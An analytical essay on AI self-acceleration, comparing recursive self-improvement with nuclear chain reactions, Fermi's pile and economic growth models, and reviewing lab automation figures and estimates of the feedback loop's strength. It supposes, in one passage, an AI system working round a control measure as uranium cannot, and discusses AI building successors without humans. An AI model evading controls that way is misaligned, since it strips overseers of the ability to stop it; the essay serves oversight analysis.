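# Historical analogies for AI self-acceleration: the nuclear chain reaction, the atomic bomb project, the Industrial Revolution and the singularity

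## What AI self-acceleration means and what a historical comparison claims

AI self-acceleration is a process in which AI systems do part of the research and engineering that produces the next AI systems, so each improvement may bring the next one sooner. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now use their own models for much of this work and publish figures on it. Nobody has yet seen where the process ends, and people who try to explain it usually compare it with past events.

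Writers compare AI self-acceleration with very different things. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by a Georgetown University centre in July 2025, describes some observers who see the early stages of an explosive feedback loop. Others class AI research tools with the programming languages that replaced machine code and the spreadsheets that replaced paper. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He wrote that humanity would then "cross a Rubicon", a reference to the river Julius Caesar crossed in 49 BC, which committed him to civil war. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic,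 several universities and elsewhere, draws comparisons with computer chips, the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb, the Apollo Program and the American regulator of nuclear power.

A spreadsheet, a river crossing and a wartime weapons project may be fair guides to different questions about AI self-acceleration, but they can hardly all be good guides to the same one. Matching each comparison to the right question takes some knowledge of how self-acceleration works.

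### Good's argument and the feedback loop

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left it implicit that this process repeats, with each machine building a successor that is better than it at building machines.

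Good's short argument leaves out a lot. He starts from a machine that already outdoes everyone, so he does not cover a period like the present, in which machines do some research tasks well and others badly. He also assumes that better design is enough, although an excellent designer may still wait months for a factory or an experiment. He does not specify how large each improvement is. If each machine improved on the previous one by only half as much as that one had improved on its own predecessor, the sequence could continue forever without getting far.

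Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, raised another difficulty in *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, an October 2026 interview in the Harvard Gazette. He described the process as a family line in which people ask a current AI system to create a better child, then ask the child to create its own. But somebody has to decide what counts as "better", and refining that definition may be one of each new system's tasks. After a few generations, the systems could be quite unlike their ancestors. Zittrain also took this as a sign of how hard it is to start such a line at all.

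The repeated loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term with a narrow and a broad sense. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. Ord uses it whenever AI systems help build better ones, however much of the work people do and whether the gains grow explosively or die out. The broad sense is more useful for comparing cases because it doesn't assume an outcome.

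Chan and colleagues split the present-day loop into two parts. As AI systems get better and faster at research tasks, they act like extra researchers, so the research workforce grows even if the company hires nobody. That larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Chan and colleagues suggest the extra labour could matter a great deal, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers as today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

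They also estimate how large the artificial workforce could become. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate on the order of ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of tests, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that they worked on for up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems have reached the level of human experts and cost no more to run than today's do. Neither is certain, so the estimate is better treated as an upper range for a future case than as a description of any company now.

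Most of the recent debate concerns software, meaning the code, data and training methods behind a model. A company can use an improved model in its own research almost at once, but better chips have to be manufactured first, and each round of improvement takes years. Good's loop could run through either software or chips, but it might run fast only through software.

### The growth equation

Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for how research turns into progress, and Chan and colleagues use it for AI:

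dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A stands for the quality of AI software, and dA/dt for the speed at which that quality rises. E is the effective amount of research labour, human or artificial. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the rate of progress changes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is below 1, the gain is smaller because researchers duplicate one another's work and lose time on coordination. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, a pattern that economists have documented in many fields. If β is above zero and the number of researchers is fixed, the percentage growth rate of A falls as A rises.

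Full automation changes this, because labour then depends on the software. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If a software advance halves the computing power each system needs, the company can run twice as many, so E doubles whenever A doubles. Substituting this into the equation gives dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c is a constant, and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). Each improvement now adds researchers, which raises the growth rate through λ, but also uses up ideas, which lowers it through β.

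Whether progress speeds up or slows down therefore depends on which exponent is larger. Chan and colleagues express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up when r is above 1, keeps the same pace when r is exactly 1, and slows down when r is below 1. Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. Both definitions put the threshold at 1, but away from it they give different values unless β equals 1, so a value of r from one paper usually can't be used in the other. From here on, r means λ/β. The values below are illustrations, chosen for easy arithmetic.

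| λ | β | r = λ/β | Ord's exponent, 1+λ−β | Time for each doubling of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 71% of the one before |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 | 84% of the one before |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | the same as the one before |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | twice the one before |

The top two rows have the same r but accelerate at different speeds, because the speed depends on the difference between λ and β. The ratio shows only which side of the threshold a process is on. Estimates of r for AI research so far centre somewhat above 1, but most have margins of error that extend below 1.

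The formula does not make clear what A measures. The step from better software to more researchers works well if A is efficiency, meaning the amount of computing that a given level of ability requires. If A is ability itself, Chan and colleagues must also assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to ability, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Ord therefore describes the efficiency version as a "labour explosion" and thinks that a model of a true intelligence explosion is still missing. He also raises a problem of scale. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo rating, the usual scale for chess strength, but Elo is logarithmic, and the same programs have improved exponentially in the underlying odds of winning. Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating can likewise depend on the scale used to measure it.

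Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow the loop. The formula includes only one of them, diminishing returns, through λ and β. The other three are limits on the computing power and data that experiments need, tasks that are hard to automate, and procedures that inherently take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more. Any of these could act as a bottleneck, a step that does not speed up with the rest and so limits the speed of the whole loop.

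The last friction involves a quantity that Ord thinks modellers have neglected, the generation time, which is how long one pass round the feedback loop takes. The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time between a birth, infection or fission and the ones it causes. Ord illustrates it with a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to cross the gap.

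The time an improvement takes varies widely in AI research. A model can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that supplies it with tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes months. Developing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. Fast loops such as scaffold rewriting affect only a small part of what makes an AI system a better researcher, and Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if the rest stays the same.

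Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, the time A takes to double. A loop that takes one second and doubles A has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. The equation above assumes that every gain feeds back instantly, with a generation time of zero. Two processes with the same r can therefore behave very differently if one must wait months for each training run. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

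### How far the laboratories have automated their own research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the work of building a leading model into engineering, which covers the code, the infrastructure and the supervision of training, and research, which covers the rest. Automation has gone further in engineering. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

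Anthropic rates AI's role in its research and development as a whole on a scale by the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, at which AI works with no human in the loop. *AI is now building AI*, by Anjaly Raj, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means level 4, at which AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, and no area reached level 5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such ratings and that using AI systems to evaluate work that AI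 systems produced carries a risk.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) for every human workday. Before June the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. Yet over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI calls the measurements preliminary, and it used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded.

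Hours of running time are weak evidence of progress. Anthropic's internal study of 16 October found that in August, agents directed by staff ran for six times as long as their operators worked. The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), cautions that this figure counts computation and tool use and does not prove that the work was useful. In some teams, reading all the output from the sessions could take more than half the working week. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the same constraint in code review, which became the slowest step once Claude wrote most of the code. Engineers call this effect Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how fast the whole can go.

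People who follow the question closely disagree about how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, disputes this and guesses that researchers working about five times faster would be enough to double progress.

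The closest thing to an outside measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that had access to Anthropic's unreleased results between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the present speed-up to the use of AI in research, and says that AI mainly assists people and does little fully autonomously. Anthropic could censor unpublished information and removed most of the material that METR thought most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. METR also warns that its index covers tasks with easily checked answers, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually low.

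AI help can double the speed of a process without making it keep accelerating on its own. The equation's simplifying assumption that labour is proportional to software quality holds only when AI does all the work. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

### How people reason from a past case

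An analogy uses a known event, the source case, to understand an unfamiliar one, the target case. In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner published an account of how people connect the two, which she called structure mapping. Her example was the comparison of an atom with the solar system. People who use it ignore features of the sun such as its heat and color, and carry over relations: the planets are lighter than the sun, the sun attracts them, and they revolve around it. Gentner argued that people prefer to carry over relations that are connected to one another, above all by cause. The attraction and the difference in mass explain why the planets revolve around the sun, so people carry over all three relations together. They leave out the fact that the sun is hotter than the planets, which is also a relation, because it explains nothing about the orbits.

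By this standard, a comparison depends on whether the causes in the source case have counterparts in the target. Surface resemblance counts for little, so the chain-reaction comparison isn't weakened because uranium and software have nothing in common. Nor does it support a comparison that both cases involve secrecy and brilliant scientists. A borrowed idea can pass this test in part. Ord, for example, takes the generation time from nuclear physics but says the fit is loose because some AI feedback loops have no clear generations.

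The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May were concerned with how officials misuse historical analogies. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they proposed that officials first write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they presume, and then list how each past event that comes to mind resembles the present and how it differs. One of their cases was the American decision in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. The memory of the 1918 pandemic strongly influenced the officials, but the pandemic they feared never came.

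Applied to AI, their first list would record as known that AI systems write most of Anthropic's code, as unclear how much this speeds up research, and as presumed that the gains will continue after full automation. The second exercise works even on a modest comparison like the spreadsheet. With both spreadsheets and AI, a person chooses the task and checks the answer, and OpenAI's figures on human intervention support this for longer AI tasks. But the comparison fits the AI tools of 2026 less well than those of 2023, because accountants did not give a spreadsheet a job of several hours and come back for the result, and a better spreadsheet did little to help design the next one.

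Such lists do not always settle an argument. Toner and colleagues found that the experts at their workshop tended to fall into two groups, one expecting rapid progress towards very advanced systems and the other an earlier plateau. The groups held different assumptions about how AI research works, and Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not be enough to make them agree.

### Process, stakes and policy

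Part of the confusion arises because people can use the same comparison to make three different claims. They may mean that AI progress will unfold as the earlier process did, that as much is at stake, or that governments should do now what they did then. Chan and colleagues make one comparison of each kind, so their paper shows how much the three differ.

Chan and colleagues compare the process of AI self-acceleration with that of chip design. Better chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips. As in Good's argument, each product improves the means of making the next. Chan and colleagues think the decisive difference is how much of the work the product does. Engineers still do much of the chip design, whereas AI systems could take over a growing share of AI research until they do all of it. Evidence about tasks, shares of the work and speeds can test a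 claim like this.

Clark makes a claim about process when he asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego. He leans towards Lego and cites Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. He argues that most advances in AI come from enlarging a system that works, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that machines can do this without radical new ideas, though more slowly than with them. As evidence on the other side, he notes that AI systems have produced no more impressive flash of insight in the ten years since the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its move 37. Zittrain mentions sceptics who go further and regard today's models as pattern-matchers, poorly suited to the conceptual leaps that improvement requires.

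Chan and colleagues use the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program to show the scale of AI investment. They write that AI companies are spending more capital, as a share of American output, than the two projects combined. This comparison concerns the size of the effort. It is not evidence about the speed of AI progress, because neither project had a product that built its own successor. Clark's Rubicon comparison also concerns the stakes, but it suggests in addition that nobody can turn back, which is open to argument. When his interviewer compared the arrival of self-improving AI to a bell that nobody can un-ring, Zittrain answered that there might be ways to reverse course, but that people might be unwilling to use them because cheap superintelligence would offer so much.

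Chan and colleagues propose that governments could require independent evaluators to work inside certain AI companies. They name two models, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. In both cases, an outside inspector oversees a private firm whose failure would harm people beyond it. A reader can accept that precedent and still reject any likeness between AI research and a chain reaction.

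People can easily slide from one claim to another without noticing, and psychologists have run experiments to see how far a metaphor alone can change people's views on policy. Agreeing that AI may matter as much as the atomic bomb does not commit someone to believing that AI capabilities will arrive suddenly, or that a government should build them in secret. Each of these claims has to be supported by its own similarities and tested against its own differences. Comparing AI inspection to nuclear inspection, for example, has to account for the fact that a nuclear inspector can check a reactor against written safety limits, while AI laboratories still lack a standard way to measure how much of their research AI does.

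## The nuclear chain reaction: does AI research have a critical point?

The growth equation for AI research behaves differently once r passes 1, which invites comparison with uranium, where a chain reaction sustains itself only if there is enough material. But fission brought two abrupt changes, and people who compare AI with nuclear weapons often confuse them. Grace (2015) separated them in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, a short article for the forecasting project AI Impacts.

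The nuclear analogy involves two different changes. The first was in the strength of explosives. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as potent as TNT, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as potent. The second change happens inside a single pile of uranium. Adding material has little effect until the pile reaches a critical mass, and then the reaction runs much faster than people can respond.

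The jump in explosive strength came from a change of fuel, not from the chain reaction as such, since older explosives also worked by chain reactions. A molecule of TNT releases around ten electronvolts when it explodes, while a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million when it splits, and engineers had no energy source in between to use first. Grace saw no obvious counterpart in AI to this gap.

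She also considered whether critical mass might explain the jump, since a fuel that does nothing in small amounts would rule out feeble nuclear bombs, but the dates don't fit. Physicists discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion, and until then nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered. Even if bombs had grown steadily stronger over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. So anyone who expects AI to leap ahead because bombs did is predicting the equivalent of a new fuel and has to say what it would be, while the pile is the better comparison for a feedback loop.

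### How Fermi's pile worked

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the first nuclear pile as his starting example in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built the pile from uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago.

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three neutrons. Some escape from the pile, some are absorbed by other atoms, and some split further nuclei. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Adding bricks raises k, because a neutron in a larger pile meets more uranium before it gets out.

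Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. As his team added layer 57, they kept the reaction down with rods covered in cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. On 2 December 1942 they pulled one rod out six inches at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would not level off. The count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

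The levelling off matters for the comparison with AI. A few uranium nuclei split spontaneously, so a pile always has a trickle of new neutrons. If k is 0.9, each of these neutrons leads on average to 0.9 neutrons in the next round, 0.81 in the one after that, and so on, for a total of ten including the original. The pile therefore settles at ten times the level the trickle alone would give, or a hundred times if k is 0.99. A pile below the threshold can greatly amplify its source, but the reaction dies out if the source stops.

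Above the threshold the number of neutrons grows as

N(t) = N₀ × k^(t/T)

where N₀ is the starting number, t the time elapsed and T the generation time. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006. Each generation was thus only 0.06% larger than the one before, and the number of neutrons needed about 1,155 generations to double.

How long that takes depends entirely on T. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, leave the nucleus at once, and in a graphite pile they cause the next fission within roughly a thousandth of a second. About 0.6% are delayed neutrons, which come from the breakdown of fission products about 13 seconds later on average. They raise the average generation time to almost a tenth of a second, because 0.6% of 13 seconds is nearly 0.08 seconds, far longer than the prompt delay. At a tenth of a second each, 1,155 generations take about two minutes.

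Without the delayed neutrons, Fermi's pile would have had a k of only 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. It therefore depended on the slowest 0.6% of its neutrons, and their delay gave people time to push a control rod back in. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled about once a second and grown a millionfold in under half a minute. Yudkowsky's figure is a doubling every tenth of a second, which implies a generation time closer to a ten-thousandth of a second, shorter than is usual for graphite. Either rate would have been too fast for a person to control by moving a rod by hand.

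A pile therefore has a second threshold just above the first. Once k passes about 1.006, the prompt neutrons can sustain the chain reaction without the delayed ones, and the pile becomes prompt critical. A rise of less than 1% in k shortens the doubling time from minutes to a fraction of a second. In a bomb, k may be around 2.3, and each generation takes about a hundred-millionth of a second.

### What carries over to AI research

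Yudkowsky wanted to present a simple process before a complicated one, and stated in a footnote that he was not arguing by analogy. He used k as shorthand for the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning the use of improved thinking ability to improve it further. He then set out three positions, each with its own argument.

If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". On many computing problems, steady performance gains take exponentially more computing power, so the return on an amount of work w grows only as the logarithm of w. For example, if w = 1,000 and the logarithm is base 2, the first round yields a gain of about 10. Adding that gain to w and repeating the process yields a gain only about 0.01 larger, and later rounds increase it by practically nothing.

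In the "intelligence combustion" view, k is slightly above 1. Yudkowsky attributed this view, without confirmation, to the economist Robin Hanson. It holds that the world economy already consists of clever agents who reinvest their discoveries, and that it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. A single AI system would add little to the work of billions of people, so growth would speed up gradually as artificial labour became cheaper.

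The "intelligence explosion" corresponds to a prompt k far above 1. Humans have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI system could do the equivalent. Yudkowsky called such a system prompt critical if it could reinvest its gains quickly, without first building new chip factories. An AI company's feedback loops run at very different speeds, and waiting for a chip factory or a three-month training run slows a loop much as delayed neutrons slowed Fermi's pile. If gains from the fast loops became large enough to sustain the process alone, the pace could change sharply even though the total strength of the feedback had barely changed.

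The thresholds match less well. A chain reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows exponentially when k is above 1, whereas AI progress is exponential when r is exactly 1, with a percentage growth rate that falls over time if r is lower and rises if r is higher. A pile or bomb with a constant k above 1 therefore corresponds to r = 1. Its reaction grows quickly, but at a constant percentage rate, because later generations of neutrons are no better at splitting uranium than the first. AI progress also continues when r is below 1. With λ = 1 and β = 2, for example, software improves by the same absolute amount every year.

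A chain reaction would have to raise its own k to match r above 1. In most reactors, heat lowers k, which steadies the reaction. In the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, the cooling water absorbed fewer neutrons as it boiled, so more power raised k, which raised power further. That accident resembles an accelerating research loop more closely than either Fermi's pile or a bomb does.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, found a better match to the chain reaction by following the effect of one extra improvement, whereas the growth equation follows total progress. His "reproduction number" is R = χa/σ, where a is the gain in research productivity that a better AI system could bring, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and the training of the next model, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. If R is above 1, the effect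 of an extra improvement grows in later rounds. If R is below 1, the effect fades, as neutrons die out in a small pile. When the feedback is instant and the quantities are constant, χa corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R equals r.

Burtsev's χ can be high when people check AI output quickly and well, and low in a fully autonomous workflow whose results keep failing their tests, so it does not measure how independently AI systems work. He also finds that the feedback delay limits how fast the effect of an improvement can grow. However much research a company does, the growth rate cannot exceed ln R divided by the delay, which is the pile's formula with R in place of k. If R were 1.5 and each round took six months, the effect would take at least ten months to double. With monthly rounds, the minimum would be under two months. Ord uses the same relation to show that a growth curve can reach infinity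 by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

Burtsev's model also reproduces the way two lumps of uranium, each too small to be critical, can become critical when brought close together, because neutrons that escape from one enter the other. If two AI laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and ideas passing between them add 0.4 in each direction, their combined R is 1.1. Improvements would then build on one another across the industry, although neither laboratory could sustain them alone. In this model, secrecy between companies acts like distance between the lumps. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a similar reason for censoring much of METR's report on the company. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as writing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap"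 for going faster.

Chain reactions also end. The Hiroshima bomb split less than 2% of its uranium before the explosion blew the rest apart and pushed k back below 1. Burtsev expects research within any one approach to AI to run out in a similar way, because using up the best ideas raises σ until R falls below 1 again. A major scientific advance could open up new research directions and restart the process.

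Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how such an ending might come early. They suppose that a model's efficiency depends on two algorithms whose compute requirements add together, and that AI systems can improve only one of them. If both need the same amount of compute at the start, making the improvable one infinitely efficient would only double the model's efficiency. They call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while until the other algorithm becomes the bottleneck.

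The pile is a poor guide to controlling AI, as Yudkowsky himself noted. A heap of uranium does not push out a cadmium rod that someone inserts, but an AI system pursuing a goal might look for ways round an obstacle. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that, if a threshold exists, slowing AI progress by half only delays the crossing, perhaps from 2032 to 2037. The same is true of a pile if its builders keep adding uranium. But Fermi's slow approach was useful because his team took measurements at every step and could have stopped, so the value of five extra years depends largely on whether anyone is measuring how close the threshold is.

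### Estimates of the loop's strength

The two cases differ most in measurement. A pile's materials, size and shape determine k, so Fermi could calculate it beforehand and check it with a neutron counter while the reaction was still safely below the threshold. Nobody can calculate r from the properties of an AI model, so researchers infer it from the history of AI research.

The usual shortcut for estimating r assumes that software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady exponential rates. The growth equation then implies that r equals the first rate divided by the second. If both triple each year, r is 1. If efficiency triples while effort only doubles, r is about 1.6.

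Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the growth equation to past progress in three areas of AI research, using the number of people who had published in each area as a stand-in for research labour. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09 in one area, 0.38 to 2.71 in another and 1.07 to 3.21 in the third. Only the third interval is entirely above 1, so the other two do not exclude a loop that slows down.

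Chan and colleagues use these results to estimate how full automation might affect software progress. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency, and calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. They assume that r stays at its estimated level and that no other bottleneck appears.

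The average λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas the theory behind the equation puts λ at 1 or less. The estimates probably credit researchers with gains that came from computers. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r look too high. Keeping the same r but setting λ to 1 would only lengthen their 17 months to about 23, but if the correction also pulled r below 1, there would be no acceleration.

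Other errors could push the estimate in the opposite direction. Most estimates of r leave out progress in post-training (the further training a model receives after pretraining) and in the tools that models use. A smarter AI system may also contribute more to research than a larger number of ordinary ones. Counting authors could distort the result in either direction, because it is unclear which neighbouring fields to include.

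Cunningham and colleagues, economists and researchers at METR and several universities, study the loop as it runs today, with people still in it. They find that AI progress could keep accelerating with no further growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs if the product of three quantities exceeded 1. The first is the return to research, essentially r, which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research effort had each been growing about threefold a year. The second is the effect of better software on capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The third is how much each extra point raises research productivity. They had almost no direct evidence on this, so they calculated that it would have to be about 15% per point for the product to reach 1.

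They then roughly estimated the actual figure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the evidence that AI helped engineers at all was inconclusive. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which puts the loop at roughly 0.6 of the strength it would need.

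Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very probably an overestimate, so the true figure may be lower. The return to research may also have fallen. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI models for its own coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing that much faster, each unit of it is producing less progress. However, 9% is an average over the whole period, and a point gained today probably helps research more than one gained in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

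Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model later put their productivity gain at about twelvefold, on average, in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That is more than the roughly tenfold gain that sixteen points at 15% each would require, but a more capable model scores more points, which raises the threshold. METR, which collected the answers from informal polls and interviews, treated them as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reasons, which were that people answered with little effort and that a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

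The most sceptical recent estimate comes from the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he writes that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which puts it between 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale where 1 is the threshold. He expects AI systems to do research on their own eventually, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough.

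Naam's most concrete evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time, and their success rate fell to 80% on tasks of around 15 minutes. On METR's coding tests, the success rate of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, fell to 80% at a task length of three hours. Naam admits that the two sets of tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain. The gap suggests that the public tests overstate AI systems' abilities. But OpenAI's success rates measure the loop only indirectly, because a system that needs frequent help may still speed up the people who help it.

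He also argued, according to Smith's summary of the debate, that there was no sign of AI progress accelerating. That argument has held up less well, because two months later METR published an estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic. METR said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

METR's finding is compatible with a loop well below the threshold. A pile with k at 0.5 also doubles the neutrons its source provides, and the total stays at double. Burtsev likewise argues that fast AI progress can come from money and staff while R is below 1, and that a loop that has just passed 1 may at first be too slow to notice. A speed-up that kept growing while staff and computing power stayed fixed would show that AI research had crossed the threshold, but no company is holding them fixed. METR saw no evidence of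 an obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months. According to Infobae, it had no confidence in this conclusion either, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

Outsiders would have trouble seeing the change in any case. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. The speed-up is clear only when unreleased models are included. Including them also explains why METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published shortly before, so the difference does not show that the pace rose between the two estimates. Mowshowitz himself thinks the "dramatic" picture was already plain from what the companies had been saying.

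The estimates differ partly because they describe different situations. Ho and Whitfill's range is for a future in which AI does all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues' figure is for the mixture of people and AI in 2025 and 2026. Both could be right, in which case the loop would cross the threshold somewhere on the way to full automation. Much of the remaining disagreement is over how quickly ideas get harder to find. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted a model and concluded that AI ideas probably are getting harder to find, with each unit of progress taking more resources than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where answers are easy to check and AI systems went from failing at simple sums to solving famous open problems in about three years.

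### Could anyone calculate the danger in advance?

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the wartime bomb project, raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb might start a runaway reaction, fusing nitrogen nuclei in the air and spreading through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon judged this practically impossible. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument against it in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first bombs.

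Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared how fast fusing nitrogen would release energy with how fast hot air would lose it as radiation. Where the physics was uncertain, they made assumptions that favoured ignition. The losses were still greater at every temperature, so a fire in the air would go out, like a chain reaction in a pile with k below 1. Even so, they called for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

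Such a calculation is accurate only if it includes all the important reactions. In 1954 American weapons designers assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in a new hydrogen bomb, would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. It reacted strongly, and the bomb exploded with the force of about 15 million tons of TNT instead of the predicted 6 million or so.

For AI, an equivalent argument would have to show that the frictions on research outweigh the gains at every level AI systems could reach. The closest argument, which Chan and colleagues cite from work by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, assumes that research experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software would not remove this constraint, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. The limited data suggest that, in that case, software alone could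 not produce an intelligence explosion. But nobody has shown that experiments must grow this way. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and may learn to do so for more.

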